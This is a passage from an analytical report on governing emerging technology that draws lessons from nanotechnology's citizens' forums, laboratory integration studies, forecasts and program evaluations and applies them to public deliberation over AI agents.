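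The lab's announcement gives no percentages, but a related survey suggests how large some of the majorities may be. For *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)*, the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that advised the forum, asked more than 1,000 people in several world regions about agents. About eight in ten preferred an agent that asks permission in high-stakes settings, even if it works more slowly. Of those who used AI at work every day, 94 percent wanted a person to step in when it made a mistake. Three-quarters of all respondents thought automatic refunds for financial errors were very important. These survey answers don't show what people would think after hearing arguments about the drawbacks of constant interruptions.

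None of the six companies has publicly attributed a product change to the forum. Cohere's chief AI officer, Joelle Pineau, said the results underscored the importance of the company's existing priorities. Even a new approval button would be weak evidence of the forum's influence, because OpenAI's Operator, an agent released in January 2025, already asked users for approval before placing an order. A company could provide better evidence by publishing its plans before a forum and reporting afterward what it had changed. The lab announced a larger forum with more companies for 2026, but no results seem to have appeared by early December.

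In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked roughly 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for an AI system, and Anthropic then trained an experimental model on the resulting principles. The experiment showed that it is technically possible for public input to shape a model's behavior directly, but no company was required to use such input.

### Users, bystanders and institutions

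The two forums differed in who paid, who set the questions and who could act.

| | Citizens' Technology Forum, 2008 | Industry-Wide Forum, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| **Who paid** | The NSF, through CNS-ASU | The lab's announcement does not say |
| **Who set the questions** | Researchers wrote the reading; participants chose concerns and wrote recommendations | The questions concerned product and policy decisions that the companies faced |
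| **Who could act** | Congress and federal agencies, which had made no commitment to respond | The six companies, for their own products |

The second arrangement has an advantage, since a company can change an agent within days, but it also encourages a narrow view of the public. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab promised in *Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum Invites Public to Weigh In* that the forum would improve "product market fit" by showing companies what users wanted. One of the two guiding questions Meta lists is where users see the most value in agents.

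The published findings match these questions. Approval, privacy and cultural norms mostly concern the person who owns the agent. The main exception is the wish to know when one is dealing with an agent, because disclosure would also protect the restaurant employee who answers an agent's call. The summaries include no findings about jobs, businesses that receive thousands of automated requests, or people who don't use agents. Participants may have raised these topics in their small groups, but the results would not include them if the survey had no questions about them.

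Having users approve an agent's actions in advance also does little to prevent interaction effects. Suppose 1,000 diners each approve their agent's plan to hold tables at three restaurants and cancel two later. Every user has given informed consent, but the restaurants still face 2,000 cancellations. A forum could explore this by having some participants play restaurant owners or diners who book by telephone, then asking everyone what rule they would accept if they didn't know which role they would have.

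The lab has asked about bystanders when the topic called for it. In another forum with Meta, 550 people considered who should decide how others may use AI-powered wearables such as smart glasses. Stanford FSI's *Information Technology* reports that Americans wanted schools and workplaces to set their own rules but favored individual choice in public spaces, where Indians slightly preferred that governments decide. The effect of many booking agents on a restaurant is harder to imagine than a stranger wearing a camera, so organizers would need to explain it in the briefing materials.

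Companies also lack the authority to deal with many higher-order effects. Alice Siu, the lab's associate director, argued in *Let the Public Govern AI* (2025) that voluntary experiments are not enough and that policymakers should create incentives for public deliberation. The government of Snohomish County, Washington, asked residents how it should use AI in its own work. New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI* reports that 40 randomly selected residents met over three weekends and approved 35 of more than 50 proposed recommendations. The county can apply these to its own offices but does not control how a private company's agents behave.

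*Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026) proposes a citizens' assembly that represents all of humanity and is independent of AI companies and national governments. Such an assembly could ask about people who never use agents without worrying about what a sponsor wants to sell. It would still need a company or government to commit to answering its recommendations, a commitment the 2008 forum never had.

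## Social scientists inside laboratories

Socio-technical integration places a social scientist among researchers who are already making decisions, whereas a citizens' forum sends its advice to people who may never act on it. Erik Fisher developed an integration method he called midstream modulation during a 33-month study at the University of Colorado, and later brought it to CNS-ASU.

In *Midstream Modulation of Technology*, Fisher, Mahajan and Mitcham compare innovation to a river, with funding and research policy upstream, the research itself midstream, and regulation and markets downstream. Governments had mostly acted upstream and downstream and overlooked the research in between. But advice from the public can change a technology only if somebody in a laboratory works differently. "Modulation" refers to small adjustments that researchers make while pursuing their own goals.

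### Four questions about a decision

The visiting scholar meets a researcher regularly, often once a week for 12 weeks, and asks about a decision the researcher will soon make. They work through four questions:

- **Opportunity:** What is there to decide?
- **Considerations:** What matters to the decision, such as cost, safety, a supervisor's wishes or the effect on other people?
- **Alternatives:** What else could the researcher do?
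- **Outcomes:** Which option is most likely, and what might follow from it?

The scholar tries to draw out the researcher's own values without suggesting any. *Enhancing translation capacities of COVID-19 researchers through interdisciplinary collaboration* (Yaddanapudi, Fisher and Hahn, 2026) describes three stages of change. Suppose a chemist always orders the same solvent because the laboratory has a contract with one supplier. The contract's influence is de facto modulation as long as the chemist doesn't notice it. The modulation becomes reflexive when the chemist notices, and deliberate when the chemist orders a safer solvent as a result.

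In *Laboratory Engagements*, Fisher (2008) described a researcher at the Colorado laboratory who was growing carbon nanotubes, which are tiny cylinders of carbon atoms.

1. The opportunity was to find out whether nanotubes would grow in a fiber.
2. Among the considerations were the fiber's size, its properties and the experimental procedure. The researcher knew of no application but thought it worth trying.
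3. The growth needed a catalyst. At first the researcher could think only of ferrocene, an iron compound, and then suggested ferrofluid, a liquid that contains magnetic particles.
4. The outcome with ferrocene was a failed experiment. Ferrofluid worked, and it spared the laboratory a messy chemical.

The researcher's 2007 dissertation reported growth inside quartz tubes and fibers as narrow as 50 micrometers. The researcher also changed a disposal method and the experimental setup, and wrote safety rules. According to *Nanotechnology and society*, a summary of the study, Fisher and his co-author had tried only to make researchers aware that they could decide differently.

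Fisher credited the discussions with saving the project. They may have, but a scientist whose first catalyst fails would probably look for another one anyway. The conversation also improved the experiment and made it cleaner, which shows why a busy laboratory might tolerate a visitor who asks so many questions. But the reported exchange didn't cover who might one day use the fibers or how other people would respond.

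### Twenty laboratories on three continents

The Socio-Technical Integration Research project (STIR) tested whether the method would work elsewhere and in less time. Ten doctoral students each studied two laboratories in similar fields but different places, mostly different countries, across North America, Europe and East Asia. *STIR* (Fisher and Guston, 2012) lists three things the project compared: the outside pressure on each laboratory to consider society, how the laboratory already responded, and whether working with a visiting scholar changed that response.

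The most common change was in how scientists described their own work. Many began by denying that they made decisions. The director of a genetics laboratory told Shannon Conley, one of the students, "We don't really make decisions around here." By the end of an exercise with her, a participant in the same study concluded that he was making a decision. This change matters because people who believe they have no choices will not look for alternatives.

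Some laboratories also changed what they did:

- A British researcher was testing whether nanoparticles in dishwasher detergent stick to plates. Tests of the wet cycle found none, and after a discussion of alternatives the researcher moved on to the dry cycle, which was much more revealing.
- Conley's laboratory started a newsletter for patients.
- An environmental engineer called a discussion of waste disposal "a waste of time", but soon stopped putting nanomaterials in the municipal trash. The engineer's group then met to decide whether they were hazardous waste and could not settle the question.

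The unresolved meeting may have been the most useful result for policymakers. It exposed a gap in the disposal rules that an official might not have noticed without knowing what the laboratory threw away.

Daan Schuurbiers, another of the students, reported his studies in the most detail. *What happens in the Lab* (Schuurbiers, 2011) describes his work with eight doctoral researchers in biology, in Delft and Arizona. He spent 8 to 12 hours a week in each laboratory for 12 weeks and worked closely with four of the researchers. The other four were controls, whom he interviewed only at the start and end.

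At one group's meeting, he pointed out that people wore gloves to protect against a toxic chemical and then opened cupboards with the same gloves. In the debate that followed, some members argued for wearing lab coats, which hardly anyone did. Within days several people had put theirs on, which safety rules had not achieved. But the controls were a poor comparison, because they belonged to the same research groups as the participants and a talk to a whole group could influence them too.

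Schuurbiers also had broader conversations with the researchers. One had chosen a mouse gene over a human one for an experiment and discussed only technical reasons with his supervisors, but he told Schuurbiers that he was uneasy about putting "a piece of human" into a microorganism. All eight researchers thought that society benefits from research, but they had trouble saying how it would benefit from theirs. Schuurbiers valued these conversations for the reflection they prompted, and acknowledged that their value was not mainly in visible changes to laboratory work.

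Eighteen months after the second study, the laboratory's director reported that only some of the changes had lasted. The lasting changes were connected to the student's existing research goals.

### Small changes among willing hosts

STIR studies are small, and their participants are unusually willing, because a laboratory has to let the scholar in and its members have to give up about an hour a week. Yaddanapudi and colleagues recruited five early-career scientists from a German COVID-19 project, a number they call fairly typical, and one left after five weeks for lack of time. One of the remaining four named only project partners and companies as stakeholders in the research in the first interview, but included anybody who uses a public space in the last. The interviewer asked the same questions both times, and after three months of conversations about society, a participant could probably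 guess which answers would please the interviewer. Fisher led STIR and also co-authored this study, so much of the evidence comes from the method's inventor and people he trained.

Most of the reported changes in practice concerned safety or method. Scientists naturally discuss their immediate work. Guston mentions a related project in which CNS-ASU researchers met five times with a laboratory group to discuss its ethical concerns. The group talked mostly about its research animals, many of them primates. Of STIR's examples, the detergent study came closest to a product's users, but its question was whether particles reach the plate, a first-order effect.

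In *Lab Work Goes Social, and Vice Versa*, the British sociologist Brian Wynne (2011) doubted that reflection in laboratories could do much more without changes elsewhere, because funders, customers and companies shape a research agenda before anyone starts an experiment. He described how British protesters destroyed field trials of genetically modified crops during a controversy that ran from about 1996 to 2004. In 2004 a review for Britain's main public funder of crop science recommended giving more priority to non-modified crops, and the funder began to redirect its money in 2007. This changed which questions laboratories studied, without any social scientist working in them. Wynne had advised on public concerns during the controversy, and other pressures may have contributed to the change. Still, the funder's decision reached far more laboratories than a visiting student could.

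### Advice too general to use

Most social scientists never enter a laboratory, so scientists can learn from them only through what they publish. *Specificity and Engagement* (Shumpert, Wolfe and colleagues, 2014) examined 91 publications from 2003 to 2010 on the ethical, legal and social issues of nanotechnology. About 64 percent treated nanotechnology as a single thing, and another 26 percent mentioned several kinds without distinguishing between them. Only 10 percent tied a concern to a particular material or technology. More than 81 percent did not single out any application.

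Scientists choosing a material need these distinctions, and a general warning about "nanotechnology" doesn't provide them. Single-walled carbon nanotubes are significantly more toxic than multi-walled ones. Medical staff have accepted iron oxide nanomaterials for disinfecting equipment but rejected them for use on the skin around a patient's catheter.

Shumpert and colleagues also interviewed 17 scientists at a nanoscience center at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. Most said that social concerns did not arise in basic research and that others would deal with them when products were closer to market. After a pause, they typically named one concern, such as health or public perception. Their answers fit the complaint that the literature was too general, but they don't prove that more specific papers would have helped, because nobody tested how the scientists would respond to such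 papers. Shumpert and colleagues were unsure what they wanted scientists to do differently.

The same criticism applies to much writing about AI. "Agents may disrupt small businesses" is too vague for an engineer to act on, whereas "Agents that hold three tables and cancel two may push restaurants into charging deposits" identifies a feature to change. For higher-order effects, being specific about the application usually helps more than being specific about the underlying model, because restaurants respond to what agents do.

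### Impact statements at NeurIPS

In 2020 AI researchers tried a much less demanding way to prompt reflection. NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, required authors to include a statement of their paper's broader impact, covering ethical questions and possible consequences for society. Authors who thought this did not apply to their paper could say so. The organizers later reported that they had sent 13 papers to ethics reviewers and rejected four on ethical grounds. In 2021 NeurIPS dropped the separate statement and asked about negative social effects in a checklist.

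*Anticipation Is More Than Prediction* (Katzman, Dillahunt and Green, 2025) draws on studies of how computer scientists handle such tasks. Researchers may name possible harms but rarely discuss how to reduce them. They focus more on harms from technical errors than on how a working system might affect a wide range of people. Many also believe they can't affect what happens later, much as scientists in the STIR laboratories at first denied making decisions.

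Another problem is that authors usually write impact statements after the research is finished, when the main choice left is whether to publish. Fisher asked his questions while the researcher could still pick another catalyst. However, a conference can ask thousands of authors its question at once, whereas STIR needed a trained person in every laboratory.

### From naming harms to acting on them

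Katzman and colleagues propose a four-step process: planning, foresight, action and governance, and evaluation. Their example is a hypothetical chatbot that the US Department of Veterans Affairs offers to veterans waiting for a counselor.

In the planning step, the team decides whom to involve, how much of the surrounding system to study, which outcomes to consider, which methods to use and how to respond to problems. If it includes the department's other services in the study, it may anticipate through foresight that managers will cite heavy use of the chatbot as a reason to cut in-person appointments. This higher-order effect could happen even if the chatbot never gave a wrong answer. For the action step, the department could agree beforehand not to use the chatbot to save money. Evaluation would include tracking whether veterans' access to care changed.

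The engineers could improve the chatbot themselves, but they would need the department's managers to protect the appointments. Katzman and colleagues therefore advise developers to involve others when a harm is outside their control, and to consider stopping if they can't reduce the risk enough.

Katzman and colleagues would judge a team by what it did rather than by whether its forecasts came true, since a forecast looks wrong if the team prevents the harm. This is reasonable, but a company could complete all four steps on paper and still release the same product. Katzman and colleagues recognize this danger. They want regulators to examine the records after a harm occurs and hold developers liable for skipping steps, and they want legal protection for employees who raise concerns. They have not shown that teams using the process make better decisions than teams without it.

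### Societal impact teams in AI companies

Some AI companies employ their own researchers to study social effects. The Verge reported in December 2025 that Anthropic's Societal Impacts team had nine members in a company of more than 2,000. The team has more access than a visiting academic would. It built Clio, a tool that groups and summarizes conversations with Claude so that staff can study patterns without reading individual exchanges. It has also published research on how people use Claude and which values appear in its responses. In March 2026 Anthropic combined the team with its economists and its Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous abilities, in a new Anthropic Institute.

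Anthropic also used Clio to find and block a network of accounts that were producing search-engine spam with Claude. This was a practical result, but it came from enforcing rules on a product already in use. A release that the company delayed or redesigned because of the team's findings would be stronger evidence of influence. Publications about how people use a model don't provide that evidence.

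Employees may also disagree with their company about what to publish. Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on preparing for very capable AI, left in 2024 partly because he wanted to publish more freely. In December 2025 Wired reported that the economist Tom Cunningham had left OpenAI after warning colleagues of a growing tension between rigorous analysis and advocacy for the company. OpenAI defended its economic research. We can't tell from two departures how often companies suppress findings, but outsiders are unlikely to learn about a study that a company never publishes.

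### What a visitor could change about an agent

Fisher's four questions would suit the design of a booking agent. The opportunity might be a decision about how many tables the agent may hold while its user chooses. An engineer would probably consider speed and the share of users who get a table, and a visiting scholar could ask who else the decision affects, which might bring in the restaurant. The alternatives would include holding only one table, or releasing the others after ten minutes. The outcomes would depend on what diners and restaurants did next.

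A change of this kind could have much wider effects than a lab coat. In the previous section's example of 1,000 diners, a single software update that limited each agent to one table would prevent all 2,000 cancellations.

Suppose half of those diners use a rival company's agent, which still holds three tables per diner. Restaurants would face 1,000 cancellations and might still demand deposits from everyone. Customers of the more considerate company would also lose popular tables to the rival's customers, and some would switch to the rival's agent. The conversation with the engineer can uncover this problem, but measuring it takes restaurant records or a trial with many agents, like Anthropic's market experiment. Solving it may take a rule from the booking site that applies to every agent.

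It is also hard for the visitor to stay independent. STIR's students were publicly funded and had university supervisors, yet Schuurbiers observed that a guest depends on the hosts' goodwill and can't let criticism spoil the relationship. When the two sides strongly disagree, the guest has no authority. Physics Today's *The larger world of nano* reports that some directors of nanoscience centers worried that the social research they housed would alert the public to risks instead of promoting the benefits. An AI company with a product to sell has at least as much reason to worry.

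A social scientist employed by the company gets better access than an outside researcher but is easier to silence. As a compromise, a university or public funder could pay a researcher who attends design meetings and may publish after a short review limited to security and users' privacy. The researcher could keep a dated log of each question raised, what the engineers had planned beforehand and what they finally did. The log would be better evidence of influence than interviews at the end, although it would not show what the engineers would have done without the researcher. The researcher could stop a release only if the company's formal release rules allowed it.

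## What the nanotechnology programs foresaw, missed and changed

A researcher's log can show how one company changed one agent. To judge the nanotechnology programs as a whole, we also need to compare forecasts with what happened and record who made them. Toxicologists, officials, market analysts and novelists made many of the best-known forecasts, so the funded social scientists deserve neither credit nor blame for those.

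### Toxic materials

Toxicologists gave the earliest warnings in 1990, ten years before the National Nanotechnology Initiative began. They reported that particles of aluminum oxide and of titanium dioxide, the white pigment in paint and many sunscreens, inflamed rats' lungs far more when they were 20 to 30 nanometers across than when they were about ten times larger. According to *Nanotechnology*, a 2013 chapter by Hansen, Maynard and colleagues for the European Environment Agency, a 1995 study found lung tumors in rats that had inhaled the fine particles for a long time, and in 2011 the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health concluded that these particles were a potential carcinogen for workers.

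Carbon nanotubes worried researchers because they look like asbestos fibers. A 2004 study found that nanotubes caused inflamed lumps in the lungs of mice. In 2008 another team placed long and short nanotubes in the body cavities of mice. The long ones caused the same kind of inflammation as long asbestos fibers, while the short ones caused no significant inflammation. This gave manufacturers a specific property to avoid, which was length. Placing fibers directly in the body bypasses the defenses of the nose and throat, but companies including BASF and Bayer later found lung inflammation in animals that had inhaled nanotubes.

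The evidence on silver nanoparticles, which manufacturers add to clothing to kill bacteria, was less clear. The particles wash out of the clothing, and in tests they harmed freshwater algae at about 4 micrograms per liter. But one estimate put the likely concentration in the environment roughly a thousand times lower, and researchers had not settled whether the particles were more harmful than ordinary dissolved silver.

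Governments acted slowly. Britain's voluntary reporting scheme received 13 submissions in two years. US chemicals law identified a substance by its molecular structure, so regulators treated nanosilver as ordinary silver. In 2009 the European Union required cosmetics makers to label nanomaterials, and in 2022 it banned titanium dioxide as a food additive because its scientists could no longer rule out damage to DNA. That ban came 32 years after the first warning, which had been about inhaling the particles rather than swallowing them.

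The toxicologists were right that small size could make a familiar material more harmful, at least in animals. Such harm is a first-order effect, and CNS-ASU deserves little credit for the warnings, since it had dropped its environmental cluster. Hansen and colleagues also mention a higher-order effect that animal tests could not have revealed. When the EU's chemicals law required companies to register their substances, one group registered carbon nanotubes as a new substance, while another, which included Bayer, treated them as ordinary graphite.

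### The backlash that did not come

The best-known social forecast was that the public would reject nanotechnology as many Europeans had rejected genetically modified crops. In 2003 the chemist Vicki Colvin told Congress that opinion of these crops had gone from "wow" to "yuck" and that nanotechnology could learn from this. *From Bio to Nano*, a British paper, called it unsurprising that many people expected nanotechnology to meet similar difficulties. In 2009 Kahan and Rejeski also warned of a divisive public conflict. Rejeski directed the Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies, so at least one of the funded programs shared the fear.

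*Anticipating public reactions to emerging sciences and technologies* (Nerlich, 2018) observed that the expected public outcry never came. Consumers did not revolt, though there was some opposition. Campaign groups disputed the industry's assurances of safety, protesters demonstrated, and environmental extremists sent bombs to nanotechnology researchers.

Arie Rip, of the Dutch program, had questioned the forecast in 2006. *Nanophobia-phobia?*, a blog post about his article, summarizes two of his arguments. First, he argued that the comparison got the history wrong, because critics had attacked genetic engineering since the 1970s and there had been no early period of general enthusiasm. Second, he argued that most of the worry about public fear, which he called nanophobia-phobia, came from people inside nanotechnology. He had seen something similar in 1982, when he found that the public disliked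 chemistry much less than chemists supposed.

Rip also pointed out that people who read *Prey*, Michael Crichton's novel about murderous swarms of tiny machines, mostly finished it more interested in nanotechnology and more positive about it. This is weak evidence, because people who choose such a novel may already enjoy technology. His historical argument was stronger, and his doubts proved justified. A funded social scientist therefore made one of the most accurate judgments about public opinion among those with a known date.

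The fear itself had effects. According to the World Economic Forum's *5 lessons from the past for the Fourth Industrial Revolution*, companies first used "nano" to sell products and then removed the word from packages and websites, although public dialogues had found fairly positive views. When researchers asked German consumers why a company might remove the word, they guessed that the ingredient had not worked, had never been there or was still to come, but not that it was still in the product. The EU's cosmetics labels, which took effect in 2013, apparently made no difference to sales.

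This is a higher-order effect of expecting a public reaction that never happened. Nanologue's publicly funded scenarios had described manufacturers who hid a nanomaterial in this way, but only after an explosion.

Nerlich left open whether the calm came despite years of public engagement or because of it. The forums alone can hardly explain it, since they reached very few people. Engagement may have worked indirectly, by bringing campaigners and companies together before a dispute hardened. Or most people may have had no reason to care about products such as trousers with a better coating. The calm is little guide to how the public will react to AI, which, as Nerlich noted in 2018, already had a much stronger hold on the public imagination.

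### Self-replicating machines and human enhancement

Some early fears concerned machines that nobody has built. The engineer Eric Drexler described self-replicating molecular machines in 1986, and Bill Joy warned a wide audience about them in 2000. In the worst case, known as gray goo, the machines would turn all matter on Earth into copies of themselves. Neither man worked for the funded centers. In 2004, Drexler and a co-author argued that manufacturing at the molecular scale would not require self-replicating machines.

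Sparrow (2008), in *Talkin' 'Bout a (Nanotechnological) Revolution*, pointed out that most people would be outraged if an unelected political group announced plans to reshape society as radically as nanotechnology's enthusiasts promised to. Citizens can object to being excluded from such plans even if the plans are likely to fail.

Human enhancement, by contrast, was CNS-ASU's own subject. The center's NanoFutures scenes show where it directed people's attention, though it did not present them as forecasts. Brain implants still mainly serve patients, such as people with paralysis or Parkinson's disease, and no prison holds its inmates with a radio-controlled drug. The scene about screening whole populations through their sewage came closest to reality. During the COVID-19 pandemic, health agencies in many countries tested sewage to track the coronavirus.

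Even this scene was only a partial success. The agencies looked for the virus's genetic material rather than residents' DNA, and epidemiologists had already used sewage to track polio for decades. The team drafted ten scenes, so one near match could be luck. The scene would have been useful if it had led a health department to prepare privacy rules before 2020, but there is no evidence that it did.

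### Markets, jobs and cancer

Officials and market analysts made the most precise forecasts. None of those below came from the social science centers, although the NSF, which funded the centers, made one of them.

| Forecast | Who made it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Nanotechnology would help eliminate suffering and death from cancer by 2015 | US National Cancer Institute, 2004 | Cancer still kills about ten million people a year |
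| A world market of $1 trillion and about two million workers by 2015 | NSF, 2001 | Depends on what counts as nanotechnology |
| $2.6 trillion in sales by 2014 | Lux Research, a consulting firm | Lux later counted $731 billion for 2012 |
| Sales of carbon nanotubes and fibers above €3 billion by 2010 | Cientifica, a consulting firm, 2006 | No reliable count |

Science 2.0's *Nanotechnology* reported Lux's $2.6 trillion forecast, which would have required sales to more than triple in the two years after 2012. The NSF's $1 trillion forecast looks much more accurate by the same count, but that count includes the full price of any product that contains a nanomaterial. If a carmaker sells a million cars at $30,000 each, and each has a nanoparticle coating worth $20, the coatings are worth $20 million and the cars $30 billion. An analyst can make the forecast look right or wrong by choosing which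 value to count.

The forecast of two million workers has the same weakness, because employment statistics don't record whether a paint factory's products contain nanoparticles. By 2015 Mihail Roco, who helped design the US initiative, was calling nanotechnology a general-purpose technology in *Nanotechnology Path to Sustainable Society*. Such a technology becomes part of many industries and is hard to count separately.

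Even existing nanotube production was uncertain. One estimate put world production at about 900 tonnes in 2003, while Cientifica put it at 65 tonnes, including fibers, in 2006. Cientifica valued that output at €144 million, so sales would have had to more than double every year to meet its forecast. The Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies counted 212 consumer products in March 2006 and 1,317 five years later, but it did not know how many units companies sold or how much nanomaterial each product contained.

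These promises mattered to the people planning for risks. The World Economic Forum article points out that regulators who start early have little to work from besides what scientists and businesses promise to deliver. If the promises are wrong, officials will prepare for the wrong products. AI agents already have users, so a regulator can at least compare a company's promises with what the agents do.

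### Vaccines and computer chips

The Pfizer-BioNTech and Moderna vaccines against COVID-19 may be the most important products the programs overlooked. They use messenger RNA, a molecule that instructs cells to make a protein. Because it breaks down quickly, the companies enclosed it in lipid nanoparticles, tiny bubbles of fat that carry it into cells. People have received billions of doses since December 2020.

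Promoters of nanotechnology had long promised better ways to deliver drugs, and a medicine that used lipid nanoparticles reached the US market in 2018. But CNS-ASU's first six scenes did not include a vaccine, and nobody at the center seems to have explored what would follow if one appeared within a year of a new disease. In 2021 some governments and employers required Covid-19 vaccination, some workers lost their jobs for refusing, and false rumors spread that the vaccines contained microchips.

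Lay people had anticipated parts of this in other settings. Some groups at the 2008 forum wanted a right to refuse enhancements, and Macnaghten's British participants told stories of bodily invasion. The programs did not foresee the vaccines, but the public discussions anticipated the mechanisms fairly well.

The vaccines are still an imperfect test of foresight, because mandates and refusals would probably have followed any effective COVID-19 vaccine. The nanoparticles mattered mainly because they helped the first vaccines arrive so soon. The test should focus on the effects of that speed, such as officials having to write rules while many people still had questions about safety.

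The social effects of computer chips are a stronger candidate for something the programs neglected. The smallest parts of a chip's transistors have measured less than 100 nanometers since the early 2000s, which meets the usual definition of nanotechnology. Modern AI depends on such chips. The privacy cluster that CNS-ASU later replaced and the 2003 Act's brief mention of AI came closest to addressing the social effects of cheap computing.

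Chipmakers had been shrinking transistors for decades but rarely called their products nanotechnology, so researchers who looked for products under that name could overlook some of the largest effects of working at the nanoscale. People who study AI agents could make a similar mistake if they watch only products sold as agents and miss, for example, a payroll program that has begun to act without supervision.

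### Iran's scenarios after ten years

Researchers in Iran went back to a set of national scenarios and asked which one had come about, which the American centers apparently never did. Iran had set up a nanotechnology council in 2001 and approved a national plan in 2004. *Potential impacts of nanotechnology development in Iran* (Ghazinoory and Heydari, 2008) presented four scenarios and tested the country's strategies against them.

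The scenarios combined three uncertainties: whether Iran would try to lead or follow other countries, whether the public would accept nanotechnology, and whether its advantages would be large. The planners considered four of the eight possible combinations probable. Ghazinoory, Saghafi and Kousari (2017), in *Taking the Long View of Nanotechnology's Societal Implications*, asked 20 academics, policymakers and company directors to rate on a three-point scale how far each outcome had come about. Their answers pointed to a combination outside those four, called "Bankrupt".

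| Scenario | Iran's strategy | Public reaction | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold mine | Lead | Acceptance | High |
| Left train | Follow | Acceptance | High |
| Gambler | Lead | Backlash | Low |
| Mirage | Follow | Backlash | Low |
| **Bankrupt (judged to be occurring)** | Lead | Acceptance | Low |

In all four probable scenarios, the public accepted nanotechnology when its advantages were high and turned against it when they were low. The experts saw low advantages but no backlash. The planners had apparently assumed that disappointment would lead to anger, but disappointed people can also lose interest, or keep buying a useful product that falls short of the original promises. The government had based its strategy on the most desirable scenario, the "gold mine", and the evaluators recommended revising the strategy.

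The panel was small and subjective, made up of twenty people chosen by the researchers, and Ghazinoory had helped write the original scenarios. Some panel members also worked on the national program, but that would more likely have made them judge it favorably. The Bankrupt story fitted only in part. In it, Iran joins the World Trade Organization and other countries lift their sanctions, but Iran had not joined when the evaluation appeared. The panel could therefore confirm the combination of three broad conditions behind the story, but not the story itself.

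The exercise took few resources and was useful because the planners learned which assumption had failed and could check it again in their next set of scenarios. The same three researchers published new scenarios in 2021, in *Societal factors affecting on innovative sustainable development of nanotechnology*.

### Evaluations of CNS-ASU

The published evaluations of CNS-ASU addressed different questions. In *Research Network Emergence*, Youtie, Shapira and colleagues (2019) examined whether the center had helped create a community of researchers. They searched two databases for work on the social side of nanotechnology up to March 2013 and linked 292 of the 1,760 publications they found to the center, which continued for another three years.

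The center produced 292 of the field's 1,760 papers, or almost 17 percent, but received 14 percent of the citations, so its papers were cited somewhat less than average. Youtie and colleagues considered its share of citations almost one-third higher than its share of papers would predict, which implies that it produced only 10 to 11 percent of the papers. The citation count also includes citations by the center's researchers to their own work.

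The evidence on collaboration is better. Youtie and colleagues mapped 467 authors who had each written at least two of the publications. The center's senior members averaged about seven co-authors each, compared with two for authors outside the center. The senior members also often linked groups that had no other connection. More than a third of the citations to the center's articles came from the physical and biological sciences. However, most authors in the field did not belong to any connected group, and a center with millions of dollars to spend would probably have many co-authors regardless of the quality of its ideas.

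The evaluators also surveyed everyone who had attended any of the center's meetings or events. Youtie and colleagues report 440 replies from 798 people and a response rate of 51.3 percent, but those counts give 55.1 percent. The difference is too small to affect the conclusions. Interviews with 80 of the respondents may have been more favorable to the center, because the evaluators chose people who had been active with it for more than a year.

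Respondents said that the center's concepts, such as anticipatory governance, had influenced them more than its methods. One group of environmental scientists had decided to study nanoparticles in products that children were likely to eat. This was a change in research, but the scientist who described the group's interest in helping society was unsure whether it came from the center ("I don't know if it's CNS"). Some European scholars did not find the concepts new, and valued the center mainly as proof that the concepts could work on a large scale.

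*An assessment of engaged social science research in nanoscale science and engineering* (Radatz, Reinsborough and colleagues, 2019) used the same survey and interviews to assess whether the center had made scientists more thoughtful about society and more responsive to it. Its co-authors included Guston and Fisher, who had both led work at the center. Fisher also co-authored the network study, which the center's own grant paid for. The evaluators knew the center well but also had an interest in its success.

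Both evaluations measured networks and capacity but didn't compare the center's scenarios with later events, so they don't show whether anyone the center trained became better at anticipating a technology's effects.

### What would count as failure

The center could reply that it never aimed to predict. Selin wrote that nobody could predict the outcomes of technological change "with any accuracy". The center's mission was to study the social side of nanotechnology, train scholars, bring scientists and the public into discussion, and make laboratories more reflective. By this standard, the center's work didn't fail just because no prison uses the imagined drug.

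But the center promised results as well as activity. The summary of its founding award, reproduced in the grant database Grantome, stated that its work "will improve deliberation and decision making". In a later annual report, CNS-ASU promised "enhanced foresight capabilities". Both promises could fail in ways that an outsider could observe.

| The center would have failed if | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
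| Decisions stayed as they would have been | Some laboratories changed their work; no federal agency is known to have acted on the citizens' forum |
| It missed important effects that others could see at the time | It had no cluster for toxicity, which toxicologists had studied since 1990, though other programs covered the subject |
| The capacity was gone when someone needed it | Many scholars moved on to other technologies; links with nanotechnology weakened |

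The evidence for the last row comes from the National Nanotechnology Coordination Office's *Responsible Development, Social Science, and the National Nanotechnology Initiative (NNI)* (2024). Eight years after CNS-ASU closed, the office invited ten social scientists to a workshop in Washington. Few of them specialized in nanotechnology. The organizers hoped to attract new people and also to revive the networks between nanotechnology and social science. The organizers reported that scholars had applied lessons from the nanotechnology years to synthetic biology and AI.

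The two national centers cost just over $23 million over about ten years, less than 3 percent of what the US government spent on nanotechnology in 2004 alone. Trained people and a few better experiments may be a fair return on that money. It is harder to show that the centers improved decisions about nanotechnology as a whole. A program on AI agents could avoid some of this uncertainty by stating at the start which decisions it is meant to influence and what result would lead its funders to end it.

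### Favorable and critical verdicts

Andrew Maynard and Sean Dudley reviewed nanotechnology's governance favorably in *Nature Nanotechnology* in 2023. In their summary for The Conversation, they credited partnerships, voluntary standards and broad consultation with laying the foundation for a technology that many products now rely on. They thought AI's developers were repeating an old mistake by leaving decisions to company leaders and technical experts.

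Maynard had been much less satisfied earlier. The Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies' *Nanotechnology* (2008) quoted him as saying that "we are not there yet". That year he co-authored the first version of Hansen's analysis, which compared nanotechnology with twelve lessons from older hazards such as PCBs. Its main criticisms were that the same agencies promoted and regulated the technology, that research on risks was not answering the important safety questions, and that the public had too little part in decisions.

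By 2013 Hansen, Maynard and their co-authors saw some progress but had not changed their main conclusion. They graded a set of European reports and laws against the twelve lessons. No report or law received the top mark on any lesson, and none considered whether something other than a nanomaterial could serve the same purpose. The marks are their own judgments, but they listed their criteria, so a reader can dispute each one.

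The two verdicts are partly compatible because they concern different things. Hansen and colleagues looked at whether governments acted on warnings, while Maynard and Dudley looked back at a technology that had become useful without a public revolt. But nanotechnology's success doesn't show that consultation caused it. Maynard and Dudley were also reviewing work they had taken part in. Maynard had advised the Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies and led a federal working group on nanotechnology's risks, and one of the two had sat on CNS-ASU's board of visitors.

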